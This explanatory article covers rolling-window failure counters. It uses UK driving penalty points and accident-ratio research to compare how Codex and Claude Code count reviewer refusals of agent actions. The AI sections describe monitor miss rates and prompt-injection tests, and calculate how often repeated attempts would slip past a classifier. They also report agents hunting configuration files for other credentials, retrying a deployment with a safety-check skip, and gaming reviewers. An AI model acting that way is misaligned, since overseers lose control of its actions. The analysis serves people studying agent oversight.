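# Rolling-window failure totals and circuit breakers, and when repeated minor failures should count as a major one

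## What a failure counter does

A failure counter adds up failures over a recent stretch of time or work and triggers a response when the total reaches a limit. Britain's penalty points system for drivers works this way. Drivers get points for motoring offences, and according to the government's guide *Penalty points (endorsements)*, anyone who builds up 12 or more within three years can lose the right to drive. Speeding carries at least 3 points, so four speeding offences in that period can lead to a ban, even though one alone usually wouldn't.

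Developers now put similar counters on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Every counter has five parts: the failure events it counts, the severity weight of each event, the rolling window over which it adds them, one or more thresholds, and the response. The driving rules are a convenient example because lawmakers had to write down all five.

### The five parts in the driving rules

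A failure event is one recorded breach, error or refused action that the counter can add. For drivers, the events are convictions for offences that carry points, and somebody has to choose which offences those are. Driving with a defective tyre brings 3 points, whereas the Highway Code's *Annex 5. Penalties* lists a fine but no points for going without a seat belt. Offences can also be added for reasons that have little to do with driving. In *Fly-tippers risk losing their driving licence under tougher court powers*, the environment ministry, Defra, promised courts the power to give 3 to 9 points for dumping waste illegally. Dumping waste is a poor guide to how somebody drives, but the government wants to deter it, and a counter can be used either to identify bad drivers or to deter unwanted conduct.

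The severity weight is the number of points an event adds to the total. The official scale in *Penalty points (endorsements)* runs from 1 to 11. Speeding carries 3 to 6 points, careless driving 3 to 9 and driving without insurance 6 to 8, and the court chooses a figure within the range. The limit is 12, so no single offence can bring an empty record to it. A court that convicts someone of dangerous driving or drink-driving must normally impose an immediate ban of at least 12 months, and section 29 of the *Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988* keeps that offence's points out of the total. The counter therefore applies mainly to minor and moderate offences.

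A failure counter can also count one event more than once. If a police officer stops a car and finds a defective tyre and no insurance, adding the points for both offences would give the driver 9 to 11 points for one stop. Section 28 of the *Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988* prevents this. When a driver commits several offences on the same occasion, only the highest number of points counts, unless the court decides otherwise and gives its reasons in public. Engineers worry about a related problem called common cause, where one underlying fault produces several failure events. The legal rule only partly covers this because it applies to offences committed on the same occasion. A driver with a faulty speedometer who speeds on three different days gets points three times.

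The rolling window is the most recent period, or the most recent number of actions, from which the counter takes its events. It moves forward continuously, unlike a calendar year, which would split a burst of offences in December and January into two totals, each below the threshold. Under section 29, a court does not add together the points for two offences committed more than three years apart. The gap is measured between the dates of the offences, so a slow trial does not help the driver. Endorsements stay on the driver's record for 4 or 11 years, depending on the offence, which is longer than they count towards the total.

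A threshold is the total that triggers a response, and a trip is the moment the total reaches it. The general threshold for drivers in Britain is 12 points, but *Penalty points (endorsements)* gives a lower one for new drivers, who lose their licence if they reach 6 points within two years of passing the test. A new driver has no long record of safe driving to set against two or three early offences. Authorities also change thresholds. CNA's *Motorists to face first licence suspension at 18 demerit points* (2026) reported that Singapore is lowering the total for a first suspension from 24 points to 18.

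Britain responds with a driving ban of at least six months under section 35 of the *Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988*. The minimum rises to a year if the driver has had one other recent ban and to two years after more than one. The section forbids courts to consider a plea that the offences were trivial, but they can accept one of "exceptional hardship". The Sentencing Council, which issues guidance to judges and magistrates, says the driver must prove the hardship and warns that losing a job is not enough in itself.

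But courts do accept the plea. Honest John's *Thousands of drivers still on UK roads* (2026) reported that 4,154 people with 12 or more speeding points could still drive legally in March 2026, according to licensing agency figures obtained by the RAC, a motoring organisation. Two of them, with 43 and 45 points, had persuaded a court that a ban would cause exceptional hardship. The total probably overstates how often courts accept the plea. Since points stay on the record after they stop counting, it may include people who have already served a ban, or whose offences were more than three years apart.

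A circuit breaker is a mechanism that stops or restricts a system automatically when it trips. The 12-point rule falls a little short of that definition, since a court stands between the total and the ban. The new-driver rule comes closer: revocation is automatic, and the driver must pass both parts of the test again. (Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, use the same term for a training method that acts on a model's internal representations, which is not the meaning here.)

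Circuit breakers for AI agents often have more than one threshold. *AgentCap* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what agents may do, gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its current value with each anomaly. Three anomalies in a row reduce the score to 0.56, 0.392 and then 0.274. After the second, the agent can no longer write data; after the third, it loses all its permissions and the system isolates it. When the developers varied the starting score, penalty, recovery rate and thresholds across 23 configurations, the number of anomalies needed to trigger isolation ranged from 1 to 10.

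*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) outlines a wider range of responses for markets where many agents trade with one another. The mildest responses raise transaction costs or slow particular agents, and the most severe one pauses all non-essential activity.

### The total as a formula

With the parts in place, the total is a short sum. Let S(t) be the total at hour t, let W be the length of the window in hours, and let event i happen at hour tᵢ with severity weight wᵢ. Then

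S(t) = Σ wᵢ, over all events i for which t − W < tᵢ ≤ t.

The total is the sum of the weights of all events in the last W hours. An event exactly W hours old no longer counts. (Under British driving law, by contrast, an offence exactly three years old still counts.) In this simplest kind of counter, a failure keeps its full weight until it expires. Designers can also make the weights decay with age, or use a CUSUM, a running total that good results reduce.

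Suppose that an AI agent works around the clock with a 24-hour window. A minor failure adds 1 point, a moderate one 3 and a major one 10. At 4 points the operator receives a warning, at 7 the system freezes the agent's permissions so that it can do only harmless work, and at 10 the agent stops. Over a little more than a day, it produces five failures:

| Hour | Failure event | Points added | Points expired since the last event | Total | Response |
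|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| 3 | Moderate | 3 | 0 | 4 | Warning |
| 9 | Moderate | 3 | 0 | 7 | Permissions frozen |
| 20 | Minor | 1 | 0 | 8 | Permissions stay frozen |
| 26 | Moderate | 3 | 1 | 10 | Stop |

The agent stops at hour 26 without having committed a major failure. By then the minor failure from hour 0 has expired, and the four later events total exactly 10.

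If the last failure had come at hour 28, the moderate failure from hour 3 would also have expired. The total would have been 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, and the agent would have kept running with frozen permissions. The same five failures, with the same severity, can therefore stop the agent or leave it running because of a two-hour difference in timing. This makes the outcome depend heavily on the length of the window, which somebody probably chose because a day is convenient.

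The same abrupt cutoff appears when failures arrive at a steady pace. An agent that commits one minor failure every two and a half hours reaches 10 points with its tenth failure, 22.5 hours after the first, and stops. An agent that commits one every two hours and forty minutes never gets past 9, because each new failure arrives just as the oldest one expires. It could continue for a year, with frozen permissions, without having to stop. Such a small difference in pace is unlikely to separate a dangerous agent from a safe one.

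The formula also doesn't adjust for how much work the agent does. An agent that handles twice as many tasks at the same quality will collect points about twice as fast. Some circuit breakers use a rate instead. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* gives the example of a medical AI system that stops recommending diagnoses if its error rate exceeds 2%. A window measured in actions has a similar effect, because the counter always adds up points over the same amount of work.

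### How a counter can go wrong, and what else a designer must settle

A false trip occurs when the system is in its normal, acceptable state. A missed pattern is a real deterioration that never brings the total to the threshold. For the same events and window, lowering the threshold can only increase trips, some of which will be false, while raising it can only increase missed patterns. The Alan Turing Institute warns that a false alarm may do more harm than the problem it was meant to prevent, especially when time is short, and that gradual degradation can stay below a threshold while damage accumulates.

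Judging whether the stop at hour 26 was a false trip requires knowing how many points a healthy agent usually collects on this kind of work, and neither the table nor the counter provides that. If a healthy agent often collects 10 points in a day, the stop was probably a false trip. If a healthy agent collects 2, the stop seems justified, and the operator might reasonably ask why it took so long.

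A streak rule trips after a set number of failures in a row. Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic, each have one set at three refused actions, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Such a rule catches an agent that keeps failing at the same thing. It would not have tripped in the worked example if the agent completed even one acceptable action between failures, as it almost certainly would have over 26 hours.

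A counter's scope determines which failures are added together. It can cover a turn, a session, an agent, a model or an organisation. Penalty points are counted per driver, whichever car the driver was in. With software the choice is less obvious, and it can change the outcome. Suppose the five failures in the table came from three agents running the same model. The first failed at hours 0 and 9, the second at hours 3 and 26, and the third at hour 20. With a counter for each agent, the totals peak at 4, 6 and 1, so the operator receives two warnings and no agent loses permissions. A single counter for the model still reaches 10 at hour 26 and stops all three agents.

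The reset rule sets how a tripped system regains its permissions and whether its total is cleared. In the version of the example where the last failure comes at hour 28, the total falls to 4 at hour 27 because the failure from hour 3 expires. If permissions return whenever the total drops below 7, the agent gets them back for one hour and then loses them again, but if a person has to approve their return, the agent may well stay frozen throughout. The formula gives the same totals either way, so the designer has to write the reset rule separately.

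British law clears a driver's total after a 12-point ban, since section 29 excludes earlier points from later sums. The ban still lengthens the next one if the driver reaches 12 points again soon enough. *Distributional AGI Safety* allows full operation to resume only after someone has classified the anomaly and, where necessary, contained it.

### The question of equivalence

In the worked example, ten minor failures within 24 hours stop the agent just as one major failure does. This is because the designer chose to count a minor failure as 1 and a major failure as 10, and to stop the agent at 10. Adding up the failures doesn't justify those choices. The total is also the same whether the agent ran into one wrong setting ten times or is getting steadily worse.

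Under the driving rules, four speeding offences at 3 points each bring a minimum ban of six months, while a single conviction for dangerous driving normally brings at least twelve. Parliament evidently thought that repeated smaller offences deserved a serious response, though a milder one than a grave offence. Anyone who builds a failure counter also has to decide, if only by picking the weights, when ten minor failures should bring the same response as one major failure.

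## How two coding agents count refused actions

In both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, a second AI model can review risky actions before they happen. Both tools count every refused action as one failure, however dangerous it was, so neither has to weight failures by severity. The two companies made mostly different choices about how many refusals to allow, over what stretch of work, and what to do at the limit.

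### From a risky action to a refusal

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, an environment where it can edit the project's files and run commands but has limited access to the network and the rest of the computer. It asks for approval when it needs to do something outside the sandbox. In Auto-review mode, the request goes to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer gets a compact transcript of the session and the exact action Codex proposes, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. It returns a decision with a rationale. If the reviewer refuses, Codex receives the rationale and is told not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. It must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user.

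Claude Code's equivalent is auto mode, which checks actions in a fixed order, according to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026. The user's rules come first and settle many actions. Claude can then read files and edit those in the working directory without review, with a few exceptions. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. When the classifier refuses an action, Claude receives a reason. In most sessions this is only the name of the matching rule, such as data exfiltration (sending private data somewhere it shouldn't go).

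The Codex reviewer can see the results of earlier commands. Claude Code leaves those results and Claude's messages out of its requests to its reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains that this prevents instructions planted in a web page from influencing the reviewer and stops Claude from talking it into a bad decision. But the reviewer also loses useful context. If Claude cancels a job that the user never mentioned by number, the reviewer can't tell whether Claude looked the number up or invented it. When Anthropic tried removing the user's messages too, the reviewer blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The information a reviewer receives therefore affects how many failures there are to count.

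A single refusal doesn't stop either agent. Anthropic calls its approach "deny-and-continue" and says a mistaken refusal usually leads to one retry, because Claude reconsiders and finds another path. The counters are for cases where that doesn't work.

### The two counters

Codex counts refusals separately for each turn, which is the work it does in response to one user message. It interrupts the turn after 3 refusals in a row, or after 10 within the last 50 reviews. Any result other than a refusal resets the streak to zero. The 50-review limit is a rolling window that advances only with new reviews, so old refusals don't drop out as time passes or as Codex does routine work inside the sandbox.

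Vaughan's *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026) traced these limits to documentation dated 11 May 2026. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists three later changes to OpenAI's reviewer in version 0.170.0, released on 18 November, but none appears to concern the limits.

When the reviewer doesn't answer in time, Codex reports a timeout rather than a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. A slow server therefore shouldn't make the agent look badly behaved. But OpenAI also says that any non-denial resets the streak of refusals. If timeouts count as non-denials, a slow server could interrupt a real streak.

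Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in the session, and users can't change either number. Claude Almanac's *Auto mode*, an unofficial copy of earlier documentation, adds that any allowed action resets the streak. The total lasts for the whole session and returns to zero only when it reaches 20. If Claude triggers the streak rule six times during a long session, and each time the user approves the action and auto mode resumes, the total is 18. Two more refusals, even hours apart, will then make Claude Code ask for approval again.

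Claude Code doesn't count every action it blocks. If a separate safety check rejects the classifier's own request, Claude Code blocks the action but adds nothing to either count. It also blocks the action when Anthropic's server does the reviewing and returns no verdict. It can stop the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict, which is in effect a second streak rule for a reviewer that isn't working.

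| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One turn | One session |
| Streak rule | 3 refusals in a row | 3 refusals in a row |
| Total | 10 in the last 50 reviews | 20 in the session |
| How the total falls | Refusals drop out after 50 reviews; a new turn starts from zero | Only by reaching 20 |
| Weight of each refusal | 1 | 1 |
| Response at the limit | Warning, and the turn ends | Manual approval; an unattended run continues |

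The two totals give different results when refusals come at a steady rate. If the reviewer refuses every fourth request in a long turn, Codex stops at the 40th review, while Claude Code would continue until the 80th. If it refuses every sixth request, no stretch of 50 reviews contains more than 9 refusals, so Codex's breaker never trips, while Claude Code would return to the user at the 120th review.

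Claude Code's total has no rolling window within the session, so even an agent that is rarely refused will reach 20 if the session lasts long enough. Codex's rule responds to the rate of refusals, which is probably a better sign of trouble in a long job. But it counts each turn separately, so an agent could be refused nine times in one turn and nine more in the next without triggering it, while Claude Code would count all 18.

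Both agents count every refusal equally, however serious the action, although their reviewers do consider seriousness. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorization, so it has to estimate the risk, but that estimate doesn't affect the count. Claude Code's default rules block wildcard deletions in a shared temporary folder and attempts to send sensitive data to outside servers. Three refused deletions in a row bring back manual approval, but a single refused attempt to send out customer records doesn't.

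Equal weights are defensible because a refused action does no damage. The counter is there to detect whether the agent is stuck, and three refused deletions may show that as well as three refused uploads. But an attempt to send out customer records is much stronger evidence of a dangerous agent than a careless clean-up is, and equal weights ignore that difference. After pausing internal use of a long-running model, OpenAI itself argued that safety also means asking what a sequence of actions is working towards, which can't be determined by counting refusals.

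### How often the reviewers refuse, and how often they are wrong

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox, and the reviewer examined the other 720, approving 713 and refusing 7. Codex continued by a safer route after 4 of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other 3. The reviewer therefore refused about one action per hundred reviews, so a turn with 10 refusals in 50 reviews has roughly twenty times the usual rate. These ratios depend on the kind of work and on how tightly the user has set the sandbox, so another company's normal rate could be quite different.

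OpenAI also ran the reviewer on requests that its staff had approved by hand in March 2026, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% weren't necessarily mistakes, since people sometimes approve things they shouldn't. On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, in which the agent takes more initiative than the user wanted. The tests also included prompt injections, in which somebody plants instructions in text that the agent will read. The reviewer caught 99.3% of those involving remote code execution, theft of secrets or uploads to outside servers. The rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses weren't serious.

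Anthropic's March post reported that the full system blocked 0.4% of benign actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. The system also missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't give Claude permission to overwrite the project's history.

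The 0.4% figure depends on the second stage of Anthropic's classifier. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision, which on its own blocked 8.5% of benign actions, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged. If mistakes were evenly spaced, a harmless session would collect 20 false refusals in about 235 tool calls with the first stage alone, and in about 5,000 with both. A limit of 20 would be nearly useless with only the first stage. Anyone who copies these limits without a similar classifier is likely to get very different results.

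By August 2026 Anthropic had reported stronger results, including a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. The classifier's miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These figures don't directly replace the 17% because the cases were different, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use.

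Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the gap may come from differences in the users or their work.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, running each one ten times. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Most of that gap probably comes from the models rather than the reviewers, since attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with the permission checks off. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

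In the study of paid testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while people caught 13.6%. This is a problem for Claude Code's counter, which hands the decision from the reviewer to a person when it trips. People's catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, and a session that has reached 20 refusals may well be a long one. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests. A request that appears after three refusals might get more attention than one in a routine series, but Anthropic's study didn't test that. Approval also switches auto mode back on, even if the user clicks through without reading.

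### What a run of refusals means

Several refusals in a row may mean that the agent keeps trying to do something it isn't allowed to do. Anthropic gave this reason for the limit in March, when it described the limit as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also says that Claude will eventually trigger a permission request if it keeps attempting blocked actions. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues say that stopping after repeated refusals makes Codex less likely to game the reviewer.

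Anthropic has seen agents behave in ways that would justify such a limit. One agent hit a login error and, without asking for permission, began searching configuration files for other credentials. After a deployment failed a safety check, another agent retried it with an option to skip the check. Agents may try to get around a refusal in the same way.

The classifier can also be at fault. Anthropic's November documentation says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier is missing context about the user's infrastructure, and it suggests that an administrator list the systems the company trusts. If Claude has to upload files to a company server that the classifier doesn't recognize, the classifier may refuse every upload even though Claude is doing exactly what the user asked.

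*The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a wider failure of this kind. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released a version of Codex with new instructions for the reviewer, which, according to Vaughan, then treated ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later. The details of the refusals rest on the account of Vaughan, an independent blogger, but the release note Vaughan quotes confirms that OpenAI was undoing a "prompting regression".

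One change to the reviewer's instructions could be the common cause of refusals in many sessions at once. Within any one session, the count would look the same as if the agent were misbehaving. Someone comparing sessions could probably tell the difference, because the refusals would have started in all of them on the day of the update. Neither counter compares sessions, since each covers only one turn or one session.

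Judging by Anthropic's March figures, most individual refusals are probably mistakes. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would correctly refuse about 8 of them and wrongly refuse about 40 harmless ones. Correct refusals would outnumber false ones only if more than roughly 1 in 200 actions were dangerous, which seems high for ordinary coding.

Streaks are harder to interpret. If mistakes happened independently at a rate of 0.4%, three in a row would be extremely rare, so a streak probably has a single cause. But that cause can just as easily be an unfamiliar server as a determined agent. Somebody has to look at the actions to tell which it is, and both products allow for this. A Codex user can approve one refused action for a single retry, though the reviewer can still refuse it. A Claude Code user can approve a blocked action from a list of recent ones.

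### Runs with nobody watching

Developers also run Claude Code from scripts, often with no one available to answer a permission request. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. By November, Anthropic had changed this so that if the run has no way to ask anyone, Claude Code blocks the refused action and Claude keeps working. Claude Code still counts refused actions in these runs, but the count no longer acts as a circuit breaker, because reaching a limit only blocks an action that would have been blocked anyway.

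The change makes sense if most repeated refusals come from missing context. A developer who leaves a job running overnight doesn't want to lose it because the classifier failed to recognize a server three times, especially if Claude could have finished the rest of the work. The change makes much less sense if the agent is trying to get around a restriction, because every new attempt is another chance for the classifier to wrongly allow the action.

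A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Let m be the chance that the classifier misses a dangerous action, and suppose that each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is then

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If attempts are independent, the March miss rate of 17% gives a 43% chance that at least one of three attempts gets through, and an 84% chance for ten. With the 7% miss rate that remained after the work with Apollo Research, the chances are 20% and 52%. Stopping after three refusals in a row prevents the later attempts, but it doesn't make a persistent agent safe.

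These figures probably overstate the danger. A classifier that has refused a command once is likely to refuse it again, and Claude usually follows its instruction to look for a safer path. Treating the attempts as independent is more realistic when the agent changes its approach each time, as the agent searching for credentials might have done. In an unattended run, Claude Code now lets such an agent keep trying for as long as the job lasts.

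## Whether minor failures predict major ones

A developer who stops an agent after ten minor failures usually believes those failures predict something worse. Safety managers in factories, railways and mines have relied on the same belief for most of a century, and researchers have tested it against accident records. The results are mixed and depend a good deal on which minor failures are counted.

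### Three reasons to add failures

The simplest reason to count failures together is that their harms add up. An agent that overcharges 1,000 customers by £5 each has cost them £5,000, and it makes sense to stop it at some total even if it would never do anything worse. The counter then works like a budget for harm, and each failure is naturally weighted by the damage it did.

Failures can also be evidence of a hidden defect, such as a badly worded instruction or a worn brake, in which case the damage so far hardly matters. Codex and Claude Code treat refused actions as such evidence.

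Finally, people and organisations should answer for their records. Many people would think it fair to ban a driver with four speeding convictions, even if that driver was no more likely than anyone else to crash. This reasoning makes less sense for a software agent, which a ban doesn't shame or deter, but it may well apply to the company that runs the agent.

Only the argument from hidden defects needs minor failures to predict major ones, and it has two steps. Suppose that 1 agent in 20 has a defect, that healthy agents average 2 minor failures a week and that defective ones average 6. If failures happen independently, the chance of exactly k failures in a week, at an average of λ, is

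e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

This gives a 1.2% chance of six failures for a healthy agent and a 16.1% chance for a defective one. An agent that has just had six failures therefore has about a 41% chance of being defective, up from 5%.

The second step is to infer the risk of a major failure from the defect. If the defect raises the weekly chance of a major failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, this agent is about seven times as likely to have one as an agent picked at random. But if the defect only makes the agent format its reports badly, it is real but unrelated to safety, and the chance is still 1 in 10,000.

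### Heinrich's triangle

The best-known claim that minor failures predict major ones comes from H. W. Heinrich, an American with a background in insurance, who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 accidents that could injure someone, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich concluded that minor injuries, because they are so much more common, are the most useful for finding the causes of accidents.

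Heinrich's "major injury" was milder than it sounds. Manuele (2011) points out in *Reviewing Heinrich* that it meant any case that went to an insurer or the state compensation commissioner, while a minor injury was a scratch or bruise that needed only first aid. The ratio therefore doesn't relate scratches to deaths, although safety managers have often used it that way.

Nobody can check the ratio, because the data behind it are missing. Manuele found that the first edition credited it to "a most interesting and absorbing study", which the fourth edition, 28 years later, described as a study of over 5,000 cases. The description of the accidents also changed, but the numbers stayed at 300, 29 and 1. In the first edition all 330 accidents had the same cause, in the second they were similar, and in the third they also involved the same person. In those proportions, 5,000 cases would include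 more than 4,500 accidents that hurt nobody, and companies rarely kept records of those. Manuele doubts that the data ever existed.

Later researchers arrived at different ratios. Frank Bird analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents without visible damage for every serious injury. In a doctoral thesis, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, Wright (2002) cites a German estimate of 70,000 near accidents for every death. Wright suggests that each kind of work has its own ratio. Railway maintenance workers tend to have either a near miss or a fatal accident, presumably because people hit by trains seldom escape with minor injuries.

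### Why a ratio isn't enough

Preventing minor accidents will reduce major ones only if the same causes produce both. Bird thought it foolish to put all the effort into a few serious injuries when there were 630 lesser incidents to work on, but the ratio of lesser incidents to serious injuries only describes what has happened.

A hypothetical factory has 300 minor injuries and 10 major ones in a year, which is close to Heinrich's ratio. Slips and cuts cause 290 of the minor injuries and 2 of the major ones, and falls from a height cause the other 10 minor injuries and 8 major ones. If the factory halves its slips and cuts, minor injuries drop by 48% and major injuries by 10%. If it halves its falls instead, major injuries drop by 40%, but minor injuries drop by less than 2%, which is too little to notice. A manager whose bonus depended on the total number of injuries would therefore target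 slips and cuts, even though targeting falls would prevent more major injuries.

Real injuries can divide in a similar way. Wright quotes American figures from the 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, which Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos revised. Handling materials caused 25% of temporary total disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity caused 13% of the deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of the lesser injuries.

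Manuele also uses insurance data to argue against the triangle. American employers' injury claims became less frequent between 1999 and 2003, but the reduction for claims of $10,000 to $50,000 was only about a third of that for claims below $2,000, and the reduction for claims above $50,000 was about a fifth. This is good evidence that major injuries don't fall in proportion to minor ones, although the expensive claims did become less frequent too.

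The frequency of injuries and the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities moved much more closely together in older national figures, falling by 80% and 67% respectively over 40 years. Wright reasonably takes this as a sign of some connection, but safer machinery or a shift towards office work could have reduced both without either affecting the other.

Mehta (2018), in *Worker fatalities at 8-year high*, reported that the US incident rate fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, while 5,190 workers died in 2016, the most in eight years. This is weak evidence against the triangle because it compares the change in a rate over 23 years with a number of deaths, which can rise simply because more people are working. It shows little more than that low injury rates can coexist with many deaths.

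### Whether near misses and accidents share causes

In safety research, the common-cause hypothesis is the claim that near misses and serious accidents have the same causes. Engineers use "common cause" more narrowly, to mean a single shared fault. Wright argues that most earlier tests of the hypothesis were invalid because they compared the number or type of accidents instead of their causes. For example, the accident type "handling materials" describes what somebody was doing when the accident happened. The cause might be poor training, which could also cause an electrocution.

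Wright's own test, which led to a 2004 article with Tjerk van der Schaaf, used 240 incidents from one British railway company. Of these, 17 injured or killed somebody, 25 caused damage and 198 were near misses. Wright sorted 750 causes of these incidents into 21 categories and compared each category's share of the causes at the three levels of severity. Only three categories differed significantly: training, procedures and "knowledge-based errors", in which somebody misjudges an unfamiliar situation. Each made up a larger share of the causes when people were hurt than in near misses. Wright concluded that the results gave the hypothesis qualified support.

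The 18 matches out of 21 are weaker support than they may seem. The most serious group had only 17 incidents, so a test could easily miss a real difference. Wright also used a stricter standard than the usual 5% for each comparison, to avoid finding differences by chance. This is normally good practice, but here it favours the hypothesis, which predicts no differences. Wright also combined the 21 categories into four broader ones. None of the four differed by the stricter standard, but two would have at 5%.

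Categories of cause can also be too wide to be useful. Almost any two failures have the same cause if the category is as wide as "human error", but knowing that wouldn't help anyone prevent either one.

On the other hand, some of the differences Wright did find may come from how the railway investigated incidents. Formal inquiries covered the more serious incidents, while the others got a shorter investigation or came from drivers' confidential reports. An inquiry is probably more likely to look into training and procedures than a driver is to mention them.

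Other tests also give mixed results. Salminen and colleagues studied 99 serious accidents in southern Finland in 1992 and found that the 20 fatal ones had a different pattern of causes from the rest. Organisational factors made up 11% of the causes in fatal accidents and 7% in the others, while work habits made up 11% and 17% respectively. In 1998 Kaplan, Battles and Mercer compared 371 near misses and actual errors in blood transfusion. The two had similar causes when the result was harmful, or could have been, but different causes when there was no ill effect. Wright considers both studies inconclusive, partly because neither looked closely at where the differences lay.

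Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses on Dutch railways. They looked only at trains that had passed a signal at danger. One might expect accidents and near misses of this kind to share causes, because the driver's mistake can be the same whether or not another train is in the way.

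### Whether a bad year predicts a death

A counter adds up failures without examining their causes, so its designer also needs to know whether the total predicts anything. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used government records of 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether a mine's lesser incidents in one year predicted a death there the next. There were 668 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year, or roughly one for every 300 years of mine operation.

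In the year before a fatal year, mines averaged 3.62 injuries with lost or restricted workdays per 200,000 hours worked, about twice the average of 1.70 before other years. The difference in raw counts is larger, about tenfold (5.48 compared with 0.53), because large mines have more injuries of all kinds, including fatal ones.

Yorio and Moore then estimated how much each additional incident changed the odds of a death the following year, first for each type of incident alone and then adjusting for hours worked and the other types. An odds ratio of 1.10 means that each additional incident multiplies the odds by 1.10.

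| Type of incident | Number recorded | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable incident without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

After the adjustment, permanently disabling injuries and incidents that hurt nobody still had measurable predictive value, but the two most common types of injury no longer did. The triangle implies instead that predictive value should decline steadily from the most severe type to the least.

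The result for incidents without injury makes more sense given that mines have to report only certain kinds, including unplanned explosions, roof falls, and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. About three quarters of the incidents without injury were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, which could easily have killed somebody.

Some of this effect may come from the type of mine, which Yorio and Moore didn't adjust for. Nearly half the mines in the study were sand and gravel mines, which are usually in the open and so have no roof to fall. If underground mines have more roof falls and also more deaths from other causes, roof falls will seem to predict deaths even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

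Severity made more difference when Yorio and Moore measured it in lost or restricted days. Allowing for hours worked, mines with more than 100 such days in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a death in the next year as mines with none. Mines with 1 to 16 days had no detectable increase. Yorio and Moore chose these groups after trying several others, so the exact figures need checking against new data.

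The study doesn't establish a fixed number of minor incidents that equals one major incident. Yorio and Moore say that about 83 incidents without injury have the same effect as one permanently disabling injury. But odds ratios multiply, so the correct number is about 25 using their unadjusted figures and roughly 16 using the adjusted ones.

A statistically significant predictor can still produce mostly false alarms. If a mine starts with a 1 in 300 chance of a fatal year, one more permanently disabling injury raises it to about 1 in 220. An inspector might sensibly visit that mine first. But if a regulator closed every such mine, more than 99% of them would have had no death in the following year even if they had stayed open.

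Yorio and Moore conclude that reducing lesser incidents should also reduce deaths, by an unknown amount. Their data don't quite establish this, because poor management could cause both the roof falls and the deaths. In that case, clearing up after roof falls faster would do little for safety, but the number of roof falls would still be a useful warning, even though it doesn't measure the cause.

*Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also concluded, with significant caveats, that lower-severity incidents can predict deaths in a later year. It analyzed the same agency's databases, so it adds little independent support.

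### Counting steps towards the same accident

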